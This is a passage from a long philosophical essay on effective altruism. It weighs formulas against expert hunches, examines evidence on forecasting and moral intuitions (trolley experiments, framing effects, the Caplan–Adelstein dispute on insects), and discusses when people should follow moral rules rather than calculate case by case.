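A formula may also leave out something that people know about an unusual case. Suppose a formula uses past orders to predict which clinics will run out of medicine. A manager who hears that the only bridge to one clinic has collapsed should ignore the formula's forecast for that clinic.

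But people see exceptions too readily. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital stopped using the formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had ever outperformed it. Kahneman and Klein suggest that real experts are often good at noticing when a situation is abnormal, but that people are poor at telling which of their own hunches are wrong. So a strong feeling about an ordinary case is usually not a good reason to overrule a formula, though something like a collapsed bridge is.

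None of this shows that effective altruists' estimates are better than an experienced person's judgement. Researchers had tested the formulas in these studies against many known outcomes. Kahneman and Klein add that a formula needs a measurable result, a large set of similar cases and conditions that stay fairly stable. An estimate of what a single policy grant will achieve lacks all three, and its main inputs may be hunches.

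Dawes's cruder method can be used even when nobody can measure the outcome. It scores each candidate on a few factors that probably matter and adds up the scores. A grantmaker could score charities on their past results, their costs and the need for their work, and would at least judge every applicant by the same factors.

### Who gets feedback in giving

Donors get very little of the feedback needed to develop accurate hunches. Someone who pays for mosquito nets for others may receive a thank-you letter, but it will look much the same whether or not the nets saved anyone.

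Even local people can't see some of the most important effects. In a village in Ituri with 160 children under five, new nets would, on GiveWell's figures, reduce the expected number of malaria deaths among those children from about 2.3 to 1.3 over the next year and a half. If the deaths are independent, a village with new nets will still have at least as many deaths as an identical village without them about 40 per cent of the time, just by chance. A local nurse therefore can't judge from experience how many lives the nets save, and has to rely on statistics from many villages. But she sees far more fevers than deaths, and might well notice if malaria cases fell by nearly half.

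She also learns quickly whether families hang up their nets and whether mothers come back for a second appointment. A village organiser finds out within days who turns up to a meeting and which local leaders keep their word. A funder should listen if such people say a delivery plan won't work, even if they can't fully explain why.

Professional grantmakers see many applications and soon learn which charities spend their money on time. They learn much less about grants meant to change a law or start a new field of research, because successes are rare and may take years to recognise. Grantees who want more money also have a reason to report good news.

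Skill at one task can give experts unwarranted confidence about a related one. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. For example, a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will sell its products but no good at judging whether its shares are cheap. Estimating the risk of human extinction is an extreme case, because nobody has had the chance to learn from seeing it happen.

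### How well people predict trial results

Trials directly test hunches about what works, because forecasters can commit to predictions before seeing the results. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017), DellaVigna and Pope ran an online experiment in which nearly 10,000 people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. Each group had a different incentive, such as a bonus or a comparison with other people's scores. The researchers showed 208 academics the results for three groups and asked them to predict the results for the other 15.

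The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. Averaging just five people's forecasts was much better than relying on one person's. But averaging forecasts, like averaging studies, can't remove a mistake that they all share.

Professors' forecasts were no more accurate than those of junior academics, and neither citations nor previous work on the topic made a difference. The academics predicted the size of the effects better than students and online workers did, but they lost this advantage when DellaVigna and Pope looked only at whether people ranked the incentives correctly. The online workers' average ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true order, compared with 0.83 for the academics.

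Past accuracy was more useful, since people who did well on some of the forecasts tended to do well on the rest. The researchers picked out a fifth of the students, mainly by their past accuracy, and this group beat the academics by 15 per cent. However, pressing keys for ten minutes is an artificial task, and the forecasters spent only a few minutes on their answers.

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined a much wider range of research, collecting 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was again informative, but forecasters tended to overestimate the effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the project's field made no difference.

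Confidence is at best an unreliable guide to accuracy. More confident forecasters were less accurate, which Vivalt (2025) attributes to overconfident individuals. Vivalt notes that most earlier research had not found this. DellaVigna and Pope had found that confidence predicted accuracy among students and online workers, but less so among academics.

Some trials in poor countries have also surprised experts. McKenzie and Miguel, in *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?*, report that three attempts to reduce irregular migration from the Gambia had smaller effects than experts predicted. In Sierra Leone, most forecasters failed to pick the best way to pay community health workers and their supervisors. Housing subsidies for refugees in Jordan had no effect on some main outcomes and made others worse. McKenzie and Miguel chose these examples to show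 why forecasts are useful, so experts may do better in a typical trial.

The Gambian case also shows that local knowledge can be out of date. Migration had fallen sharply by the time the programmes began, but local experts still greatly overestimated it. Living in the country didn't give them up-to-date national figures.

Officials who choose programmes seem especially prone to optimism. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found that policymakers expected better results from development programmes than researchers did, and were more certain despite knowing less about the programmes. When shown study results, all the groups of participants changed their minds more in response to good news than bad, and paid little attention to how precise the estimates were.

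Policymakers also give great weight to local advice. In an experiment in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024), policymakers would accept a programme that raised enrolment by 5.4 percentage points less if a local expert recommended it. Most programmes don't raise enrolment by that much in total. Giving advice this much weight makes sense if the expert has seen similar programmes succeed and fail, but not if the expert simply lives nearby.

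### Whose hunches deserve weight

Before trusting a hunch, a donor can ask how many similar cases the person has seen and how soon they found out what happened. The donor with 5,000 dollars who feels sure that the hospice is well run has seen one hospice and liked its director. A nurse who has worked in several hospices has cared for hundreds of patients, and learns within hours whether a change of drugs has eased someone's pain. If she thinks the hospice neglects its patients, the donor should take her hunch seriously. But she can't know from this experience whether the money would do more good at the hospice than if it were spent on bed nets.

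For a new, untested programme, the donor would do better to ask at least five people separately and average their answers, giving more weight to people who have predicted well before. The donor should then lower the average, since forecasters tend to be too optimistic. Nobody's hunch about a programme's effects several decades from now deserves much weight, however eminent or confident the person is.

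Grantmakers can also find out how good their own hunches are. Dawes advised clinicians to write down their predictions about patients and check them later, because people remember their successes better than their failures. A grantmaker who did this for a few years might discover that they are good at predicting which charities will deliver on time but poor at predicting which programmes will work.

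## Moral intuitions as evidence about right and wrong

Nobody can check a moral intuition against results the way a grantmaker can check a hunch about a charity. Yet even people who calculate rely on moral intuitions and have to decide which ones to trust. GiveWell's staff can estimate how many children die of malaria, but no measurement shows that suffering is bad or that a stranger's death matters as much as a neighbour's. A survey of moral weights shows only what people prefer, and someone still has to judge whether those preferences are the right ones to follow. Harman notes in *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) that Singer's argument for famine relief also rests on an intuition, the one about the drowning child.

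### Ross's list of duties

The philosopher W. D. Ross trusted many moral intuitions. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he argued that thoughtful people can see, without deriving it from anything else, that they have several different duties: to keep promises, make up for harm they have done, repay kindness, distribute benefits fairly, help others, improve themselves and avoid injuring anyone. Ross called these prima facie duties. Each always counts in favour of an act that fulfils it, but a weightier duty can override it. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend should miss the appointment if that is the only way to help the victims of an accident.

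Ross tested utilitarianism with a case in which keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good for one person, while breaking it would do 1,001 units for someone else. A utilitarian has to recommend breaking it. Ross thought this was clearly mistaken, and that only a much larger gain could justify breaking the promise.

His list describes the donor's problem well. The promise and the care the donor's father received are both reasons to give to the hospice, and the duty to help others is a reason to fund the nets. But Ross had no formula for weighing these duties against each other. He thought the general duties were as self-evident as the axioms of mathematics, while any judgement about which duty takes priority in a particular case was only probable opinion. Two donors could accept his whole list and still disagree about where to give the 5,000 dollars, with no agreed way to settle it.

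### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

The American political philosopher John Rawls proposed a way to test such judgements in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called its goal reflective equilibrium. A person starts with the moral judgements they make calmly and without a personal stake, then looks for principles that would explain them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure.

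For example, someone might begin with the principle that people should always do whatever has the best total results. The philosopher H. J. McCloskey imagined a sheriff who could stop a mob from lynching half a dozen innocent people by framing one innocent man. Most people judge that the sheriff must not do it, so the person might add a principle against punishing the innocent. But all courts sometimes convict innocent people by mistake, and abolishing courts would be worse, so the person would have to narrow the new principle to cover only people known to be innocent. Sometimes people keep the principle and reject the intuition instead. Someone convinced that distance makes no moral difference might give up the feeling that it is fine to ignore children dying abroad.

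Rawls compared this with science, where researchers look for the theory that best fits the data but may discard an odd result. Singer rejects the comparison in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). He argues that a scientific theory has to explain observations, but a moral theory tells people what to do and doesn't have to explain why they hold their moral views. It could contradict every common intuition and still be right. He adds that many people's feelings about suicide and euthanasia may come from nearly 2,000 years of Christian teaching, even if they no longer believe it.

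The philosopher Norman Daniels defended a wider version of the method, in which people also consider scientific findings and arguments about where their intuitions come from. Singer doesn't object to this version but thinks it is almost empty, because it allows people to reject all the judgements they started with. It does at least require them to say which belief they are giving up and why. But two people who start from very different judgements may still disagree after each has reached an equilibrium.

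### The trolley experiments

Singer draws on two lines of psychological research to argue for discounting many moral intuitions. In one, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said it was wrong. They mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, but didn't change their minds when they remembered that the story ruled these out. Haidt concluded that people usually make moral judgements intuitively and find reasons afterwards.

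The other line of research concerns two imaginary cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say it is right to divert it. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a very large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people say this is wrong, although it would also kill one person and save five.

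Philosophers have struggled to justify the difference. An obvious suggestion is that pushing uses the stranger as a means, while diverting the trolley doesn't use the person on the side track. But most people also accept diverting the trolley when the side track loops back towards the five and the trolley will stop only because it hits a large man lying on the loop, even though this uses him as a means.

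Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, set out to explain the difference rather than justify it. His team suspected that the thought of pushing someone to their death sets off a strong emotional reaction, and that without this reaction people just compare the numbers. Brain scans are too noisy for a comparison of only two cases, so the team wrote roughly 60 dilemmas. About a third were "personal", meaning that the act would seriously injure particular people by creating a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one. Another third were moral but impersonal, and the rest had nothing to do with morality.

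The first paper, in 2001, reported two experiments with nine people each. Participants read each dilemma in a brain scanner and pressed a button to say whether the act was appropriate. The team later tested 32 more people. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with reasoning and working memory. The 2001 paper also reported that people took 6.8 seconds on average to approve of a personal harm and 5.0 seconds to reject one, as if those who approved had to overcome their first reaction.

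Singer explains this by evolution. For most of human history people lived in small groups and could attack each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they evolved an immediate horror of such acts. Nobody could kill with a railway switch until about two centuries ago, which is far too recent for a similar reaction to evolve. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing is old or new, so he concludes that people should discount the difference and push the stranger. He thinks the judgement that five deaths are worse than one is more like a "rational intuition", because evolution gave people little general concern for strangers.

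### Berker's objection

*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) shows that some of this evidence is weaker than it first appeared. The difference in response times came partly from cases with an obvious answer, such as one in which an architect considers pushing an unpleasant boss off a building to be rid of him. Almost everyone quickly said no, which lowered the average time for rejecting a personal harm. When Greene's team removed such cases, they found no reliable difference.

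The dilemmas were also poorly sorted. When two other researchers asked five moral philosophers to classify them, most of the five thought that only about a quarter of the personal dilemmas they examined involved a choice between a utilitarian option and a deontological one. At least one brain area associated with emotion was also more active when people gave the utilitarian answer to personal dilemmas.

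In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene replied to a reanalysis of his response-time data by pointing to other research that supports his theory. Some of that evidence now looks weaker too. If utilitarian answers depend on deliberate reasoning, people should give fewer of them when they are hurried or distracted. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled the experiments testing this prediction and found an effect in the predicted direction that was not statistically significant.

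Berker's main objection would apply even if all the findings were solid. Singer and Greene argue that deontological intuitions respond to how close and physical a harm is, that this makes no moral difference, and that people should therefore discount these intuitions. Berker replies that the second step is itself a moral judgement, which no brain scan supports, and that the argument would be just as strong without any mention of the brain.

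Berker thinks the appeal to evolution adds nothing either. Evolution presumably also shaped the intuition that five deaths are worse than one, as well as people's ability to do mathematics, and nobody rejects arithmetic for that reason. A deontologist can also reply that utilitarian intuitions miss something that matters, such as the fact that the five and the one are all separate people, which returns the two sides to the disagreement they had before the brain-scan studies.

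Berker does allow that neuroscience can suggest what an intuition responds to. For example, if a brain area that helps people recognise intentional acts is active during some dilemmas, their judgements in those dilemmas may depend on intention. Once researchers know what an intuition responds to, people can ask whether that factor should matter. They may disagree about physical force, but hardly anyone thinks the order of the questions should matter.

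### Changing the order and the wording

But the order of the cases does affect people's answers. People who first consider pushing the stranger tend to be less willing to divert the trolley. Wording also affects answers, as Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1981. They asked participants to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When other participants read that 400 people would die under it, only 22 per cent chose it.

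Training in philosophy doesn't seem to make moral judgments less sensitive to the order and wording of cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, gave trolley cases and a version of the disease problem to professional philosophers and other academics. Order and wording influenced the philosophers at least as much as the other academics. Making people wait and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case didn't reduce the effects. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that the influence of order remained even after the researchers allowed for expertise and familiarity with the cases, and that later studies have confirmed the findings.

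The average effect of wording is fairly small, though. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined studies that described the same options in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. Answers to the two wordings differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average, but only by 0.22 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If half the people who read one wording approve of an act, a difference of 0.22 means roughly 59 per cent of those who read the other will.

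Using a foreign language has a similar effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, pooled 46 samples with 9,672 participants. People's answers to personal dilemmas were 0.32 standard deviations more utilitarian when they read the dilemmas in a foreign language. There was no clear effect for impersonal dilemmas or everyday moral judgements. This fits Greene's theory if a foreign language weakens emotional reactions, but it doesn't show whether weaker reactions lead to better judgements.

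Averages can also hide how many people change their minds. Suppose 60 per cent of one group approve of an act, and 50 per cent of another group approve after reading a different wording. If everyone had answered both versions, between 10 and 90 per cent might have changed their answer, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore asked the same people about both versions, and concluded that their findings strengthened the case against the reliability of moral judgements.

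Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues that framing effects are too infrequent to show that moral intuitions in general are unreliable. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, replies that philosophers who use intuitions would still have a problem. Small error rates add up, so if each judgement has a 10 per cent chance of depending on the wording, a theory that relies on ten of them has about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one that does.

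Researchers mostly choose hard or unusual cases for these experiments, and a change of wording is unlikely to persuade anyone that slavery is acceptable. The results therefore cast most doubt on theories drawn confidently from strange examples. They are also a problem for people who rely on calculation. GiveWell, for example, bases its moral weights partly on what people said when asked to compare lives with cash. Asking each question in several ways, as IDinsight did in its 2025 surveys, is a sensible response.

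### Learned intuitions and general ones

Greene later relied less on where intuitions come from and more on what intuition and reasoning are each good for. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2013), he compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Gut reactions are quick but inflexible, while conscious reasoning is slow but can handle new problems. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014), he argues that a better understanding of moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism. In his view, people should rely more on reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar, because neither evolution, their culture nor their own experience has trained their reactions to it.

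It isn't always clear what counts as unfamiliar, the weakness that Dale (2020) examines in *Neurons and normativity*. Few people have seen a runaway trolley, but pushing someone is a familiar act. Sending money to save a stranger on another continent may be a better example of something unfamiliar, since for most of history nobody could do it.

Railton thinks moral intuitions are more flexible than Greene's camera analogy implies. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), he argues that emotions are part of a learning system. As people live with others, they develop a sense of how acts are likely to turn out and what those acts reveal about the person who does them. An intuition can draw on this sense, just as a fluent speaker notices bad grammar without thinking of a rule.

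Railton also asked students about new versions of the trolley case. Most thought it wrong to beckon to the large man so that he walks off the footbridge, even though nobody touches him. But most accepted pushing a man onto a suicide bomber to save the passengers on a bus. So people can't be objecting only to physical contact in the footbridge case. Railton suggests that they also sense that someone willing to kill a bystander in that case would be dangerous to have around.

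This makes it reasonable to trust people's feelings about cruelty, betrayal and humiliation in everyday life, where people often get the repeated experience and quick feedback that reliable hunches require. But the feedback mostly shows how other people react, not whether an act is right. A child in a slave-owning family would have learned from parents and neighbours to feel comfortable with slavery, and been punished for objecting.

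In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), the philosopher Michael Huemer says he thinks all moral knowledge depends on intuition, but that people should discount the kinds of intuition most prone to known biases, such as self-interest, disgust and the customs of their own society. These biases mainly affect judgements about particular people and practices. They have much less effect on intuitions about formal principles, such as the principle that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

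General principles can mislead too, because people may accept one without thinking of the cases where it fails. In Beckstead and Thomas's example of the devil, anyone who accepts each swap of tickets and also accepts Huemer's principle has to prefer almost certain death tonight to a sure year of happy life. The principle may still be true, but people can't see what accepting it commits them to until they consider such cases.

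### Caplan's appeal to common sense

The economist Bryan Caplan admires Huemer but trusts much more specific intuitions. He argued in *EA: The Good, the Bad, and the Buggy* (28 September 2026) that effective altruists lack common sense, citing mainly their concern for insects and their fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. When people complained that he had given no argument, he replied that an argument should lead from obvious premises to a less obvious conclusion. If the conclusion is extremely implausible, he said, its denial is extremely obvious, so people have more reason to reject a premise than to accept the conclusion. He thought "It's obvious. The end." was the right answer to someone who asks for an argument that human wellbeing matters.

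The logic is sound. Suppose an argument has five independent premises, and someone is 90 per cent sure of each. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If the argument is valid and there is no other evidence, the conclusion is at least 59 per cent likely. But the person may also have had a strong intuition against the conclusion before hearing the argument. Since the premises can't all be true while the conclusion is false, the person has to rule out that combination:

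new probability of the conclusion = c ÷ [1 − p × (1 − c)]

Here c is how likely the conclusion seemed before the argument, and p is the chance that all the premises are true. The formula assumes that the intuition and the premises are independent pieces of evidence.

| Premises | Chance that all are true | If the conclusion seemed 5% likely | If it seemed 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 90% | 59% | 11% | 51% |
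| Three at 90% | 73% | 16% | 61% |
| Five at 99% | 95% | 52% | 90% |

A person who was 95 per cent sure that the conclusion was false can therefore hear a fairly good argument for it and reasonably still be 89 per cent sure that it is false. If they were only 70 per cent sure, the same argument should leave them undecided. How sure they should be after hearing the argument depends on how confident they were entitled to be at the start.

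The philosopher Walter Veit answered the next day in *Bryan Caplan vs Effective Altruism* (2026), calling Caplan's method pseudo-philosophy and his moral judgements overconfident. The method could protect prejudice, since a slave owner could also have found it obvious that slaves' interests counted for little and so dismissed any argument against slavery.

Veit replies that nobody can assess the risk from AI without studying the evidence, and that people who develop the technology share the concern. He also cites a poll in which about 9 per cent of the British public thought AI might doom humanity. That figure doesn't help him much, because it suggests that most people agree with Caplan. But the claim that AI will not cause a catastrophe is a prediction, and ordinary experience gives people no feedback on such predictions. Caplan would also need to be extremely confident to dismiss the risk,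 because being 95 per cent sure that there will be no catastrophe leaves a 5 per cent chance of one, which is more than enough to justify precautions.

### The argument about insects

In *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein splits the argument into three steps and asks which one is surprising. The steps are that suffering is bad, that whatever causes most of the world's suffering is therefore very bad, and that insects, in expectation, experience most of the world's suffering. Only the last step, which is a factual claim, is hard to believe.

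Adelstein illustrates this with a world in which scientists discover that every square inch of wall is in agony. People there would have to conclude that building houses is terrible. This sounds absurd only because real walls don't feel anything, and people in that world would be foolish to reject the discovery on the grounds that building houses is obviously fine.

The surprising step depends on the large number of insects, which Adelstein estimates at about 100 million for each person. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that insects feel anything. Nobody knows how much each would suffer if they do. Insects would account for 100 times as much expected suffering as people if each suffers a ten-thousandth as much as a person, but only a hundredth as much if each suffers a hundred-millionth as much.

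Caplan also makes a moral objection. He says that suffering matters far less in a creature with low intelligence, and that many people think a human headache is obviously worse than a mouse's painful death. Adelstein replies that a person on fire isn't reasoning about anything, so it is hard to see why their intelligence would make the pain worse. He adds that Caplan's view seems to allow people to torture severely disabled humans for trivial reasons. This is a serious problem for Caplan, because most people are at least as sure that such torture is wrong as they are that insects don't matter.

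Caplan doesn't always defer to common sense himself. According to Adelstein, he thinks immigration restrictions are worse than the Jim Crow laws that segregated Black Americans, a view most people would find outrageous. Huemer, whom Caplan calls the best philosopher, thinks insects matter a lot.

### When a firm judgement deserves its firmness

Many moral views that once seemed obvious now look like prejudice. In 1958 a Gallup poll found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people, and in 2021 the figure was 94 per cent. Singer mentions that in 1907 the philosopher Hastings Rashdall thought he could refute one form of utilitarianism by pointing out that it couldn't explain the value of sexual purity. Few philosophers would now consider that a strong objection.

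Arguments have also led people to do terrible things that a simple moral conviction would have prevented. In the early twentieth century, many scientists and judges accepted arguments for sterilising people they considered unfit, and American states sterilised more than 60,000. Someone who refused to consider this would have been right, even if they couldn't say which premise was false.

The people who defended slavery or bans on interracial marriage mostly gained from these practices or had little to lose. They rarely heard from the people harmed, and many relied on false beliefs about race. By contrast, people in societies that disagree about much else share the conviction that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. This conviction doesn't depend on who benefits, and learning more about what the child feels only strengthens it. A person can reasonably be more certain of it than of any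 five-premise argument against it.

The judgement that insects don't matter is much less secure. Most people formed it without considering whether insects feel pain, and being wrong would be very inconvenient for them. Adelstein points out that insects' small size and strange appearance make it hard to sympathise with them, and that people respond poorly to large numbers. He suggests imagining 100 million creatures with human bodies and insect minds, starving and twitching in pain. But the human bodies may lead people to imagine human feelings too, which could replace one bias with another.

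For these reasons, someone who starts out 95 per cent sure that insects don't matter should probably be less confident, and should pay more attention to biologists' findings on whether insects feel pain, although none of this shows that insects do matter.

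## Moral rules against case-by-case calculation

A person who thought it obviously wrong to sterilise people against their will could reject the arguments for doing it without finding the flaw in them. People who live by moral rules want the same protection from bad arguments in ordinary life. They decide in advance not to lie, steal or break promises, and they don't reopen the question whenever an exception looks useful.

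The two people who defended the promise to the hospice did so for different reasons. One thought that keeping promises does more good, and the other thought that a promise matters whatever the results. These reasons usually favour the same act, but they favour different acts when somebody really can do more good by breaking a rule.

### Rules as tools for good results

John Stuart Mill defended moral rules as practical tools in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Critics had complained that nobody has time to work out how an act will affect general happiness before doing it. Mill answered that people have had the whole of human history to learn how different kinds of acts affect happiness, so nobody tempted to rob a neighbour has to ask for the first time whether theft makes people unhappy. He called these lessons secondary principles, and compared them to the almanac that sailors take to sea because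 they can't stop to do the astronomical calculations. He thought people could improve these principles over time, and needed to appeal directly to happiness only when two of them conflicted.

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore was stricter. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he accepted that breaking a useful rule must sometimes have better results, but argued that people can never know when, and so should never break it. Someone who thinks they have found an exception is probably wrong, especially if they badly want what they would gain. Even if they are right, others may follow their example in the wrong cases. Moore applied this only to rules that are clearly useful and that most people already keep. Where a rule was doubtful or widely ignored, he wanted people to consider the likely results of their own act.

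R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, developed the two-level view in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge, instant reasoning and no selfish bias, who could find the best act in every case by calculating. At the other extreme, he imagined someone who can't reason this way and has to rely on rules learned from others. Real people fall in between. Hare thought they should spend most of their lives at the intuitive level, following fairly simple rules and feeling guilty when they break them. In calmer moments they can move to the critical level and use utilitarian reasoning to choose their rules or settle conflicts between them.

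This gives utilitarians an answer to McCloskey's case of the sheriff who could prevent a lynching by framing an innocent man. A real sheriff could hardly ever be sure that the mob would kill, that framing the man would stop it, and that nobody would find out. Utilitarians should therefore want sheriffs who would never consider framing someone, and it makes sense for utilitarians themselves to be horrified by the idea.

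Hare gave no precise test for when to move from one level to the other. This is a serious gap, because people are most tempted to reconsider a rule when they stand to gain from breaking it. The philosopher Bernard Williams also doubted that people could keep the levels separate. Someone who sees honesty as merely a useful habit may find it hard to keep treating it as important in itself. But many people seem to manage something similar. A doctor may believe in confidentiality because patients who trust their doctors get better care, and still be ashamed of gossiping about a patient.

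Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) gives a reason to expect people to err in their own favor when they make exceptions to moral rules. He suggests that humans evolved to seize power while sincerely believing that this would help their group, and then to use the power for themselves. If so, a person's feeling that their cheating would benefit everyone is weak evidence that it would. Yudkowsky therefore recommends the paradoxical-sounding rule that, for the good of the tribe, people should not cheat to gain power even when doing so would be good for the tribe.

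Yudkowsky also considers the footbridge case, in which people are supposed to know for certain that pushing the stranger is the only way to save the five. One possible answer is that no human could be in that position, though he admits this looks like a dodge. He remains a consequentialist and would not impose such rules on an AI that estimated consequences accurately. Creatures that exaggerated the harm they did to others would need the opposite rule, or they would be afraid to breathe in case they used up someone else's oxygen. His evolutionary story is speculative, but his argument depends mainly on the more modest claim that people overrate plans that benefit themselves.

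All these writers make rules part of the decision procedure and keep good results as the standard of rightness. Hooker's rule consequentialism makes rules part of the standard too. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the best code of rules, which is the one with the highest expected value if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted it, after counting the burden of teaching it. Complicated codes are hard to teach and easy to misapply, so the best one contains fairly simple rules. One of them, a rule to prevent disasters, takes priority over the others. Hooker would therefore say it is wrong to break a promise just to do slightly more good, an act Hare's archangel would call right.

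### The charge of rule worship

J. J. C. Smart, a philosopher who taught in Adelaide, thought it made no sense for anyone who cares about results to keep a rule when they know that breaking it would do more good. He called this "rule worship". In a 1956 article, he imagined two men on a desert island. One is dying and makes the other promise to give his gold to the South Australian Jockey Club. After his rescue, the survivor instead gives it to the Royal Adelaide Hospital, which badly needs an X-ray machine. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it can't weaken people's trust in promises generally. Smart thought only a heartless person could object.

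Rule consequentialists could add an exception for such cases. But if they add one for every case in which breaking the rule would do more good, their code will require exactly the same acts as ordinary utilitarianism. David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that some versions of the theory collapse in this way. Rule consequentialists therefore seem to have to choose between worshipping rules and giving up what makes their theory distinctive.

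Hooker replies that a code with such an exception would not be the best one. If everyone learned to keep promises except when breaking them would do more good, people would make mistakes and favour themselves, and nobody could rely on a promise. He also denies starting from the aim of producing as much good as possible. He supports rule consequentialism because it fits people's considered moral judgements better than its rivals do, so he can consistently forbid an act that would do more good. But his theory then depends on moral intuitions, and Smart thought people should give up intuitions like the one about the gold.

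Rawls gave a different answer in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), arguing that some rules create the activity they govern. A baseball player who has had three strikes can't ask for a fourth on the grounds that it would make everyone happier, because then he would no longer be playing baseball. Similarly, a person who says "I'll do it unless something better comes up" hasn't promised anything. Utilitarians can argue about whether to have the practice of promising, but someone who has made a promise can't use a small gain in general happiness as an excuse for breaking it. The practice allows other excuses, such as serious illness.

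Rawls applied the same idea to punishment. He imagined an institution that allowed officials to punish innocent people secretly whenever they thought this would do the most good. Utilitarians have a good reason not to set up such an institution, because it looks terrible once people ask who would hold this power and how anyone could tell whether a prisoner was guilty. But Rawls's account of promising doesn't fully answer Smart, because the survivor can admit that he is breaking a promise and still ask why he shouldn't. It also doesn't explain the rule against killing, since people could kill each other before anyone had made rules about it.

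### How often a rule-breaker has to be right

Smart's survivor knows that the hospital will do more good with the gold, whereas Moore thought people never know such things. Their disagreement is therefore partly about how well people recognise exceptions. In 1983, the economist Ronald Heiner worked out how well they need to do so. As Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, explains the argument, a person should allow exceptions only if:

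p × r × g > (1 − p) × w × l

or, rearranged:

r ÷ w > (l ÷ g) × (1 − p) ÷ p

Here p is the share of cases that are true exceptions, r is the chance that the person breaks the rule when they should, and w is the chance that they break it when they shouldn't. The gain from a correct breach is g, and the loss from a mistaken one is l.

Suppose 1 per cent of cases are true exceptions to a rule, a person recognises 90 per cent of them, and breaking the rule by mistake does five times as much harm as breaking it correctly does good. In 10,000 decisions there will be 100 true exceptions, and the person will correctly break the rule in 90 of them. Eighteen mistaken breaches would cancel out the good this does, so the person does more good than harm only by wrongly breaking the rule in fewer than about 0.2 per cent of the 9,900 ordinary cases. Someone who wrongly broke it in 1 per cent of ordinary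 cases might seem careful, but would do more than five times as much harm as good.

The table shows how much this depends on the situation. It assumes throughout that the person recognises 90 per cent of true exceptions.

| Share of cases that are true exceptions | Loss from a mistaken breach, compared with the gain from a correct one | Highest rate of mistaken breaches in ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
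| 1% | 5 times | 0.18% |
| 1% | the same | 0.9% |
| 10% | 5 times | 2% |
| 50% | 5 times | 18% |
| 1% | one-hundredth | 91% |

The last row supports Hooker's rule about disasters. Someone who takes a boat without permission because a child seems to be drowning may save a life, and risks little if they are mistaken. But the gain is an estimate, and a person who wants to break a rule can easily exaggerate the disaster they hope to prevent. It is safer to make such exceptions only when the danger would be obvious to people who don't share one's aims.

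Heiner thought people would be especially unreliable in unusual situations, where they have had little practice. Heiner (1990) argues in *Rule-governed behavior in evolution and human society* that people who choose imperfectly therefore have reason to follow rules suited to recurring situations, and that they tend to ignore relevant information even when it is free. This can leave them badly prepared for rare events. Heiner uses the same reasoning to explain why people often fail to insure against unlikely disasters, in a passage that Macroresilience quotes in *Knightian uncertainty and the resilience stability trade off* (2010).

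An example in Langlois helps answer Smart. A person can either tailor each act to the situation, earning 3 points if they judge it correctly and nothing if they don't, or always do the same general-purpose thing and earn 2 points. The general-purpose act is never the best one available. But someone who judges correctly only 60 per cent of the time would average 1.8 points by tailoring, so they do better by following the rule. Tailoring is better only for people who are right more than two-thirds of the time.

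In *Rule-following, expertise, and rationality*, Langlois (1998) notes a limit to Heiner's argument. If people need rules only because their reasoning ability is limited, then abler people need fewer of them. This is a problem for anyone who wants rules to bind everyone equally. The argument also invites clever people to exempt themselves, although being good at arithmetic doesn't make someone good at noticing their own bias. Anyone who searches through many possible exceptions for the most valuable one will also run into the optimizer's curse.

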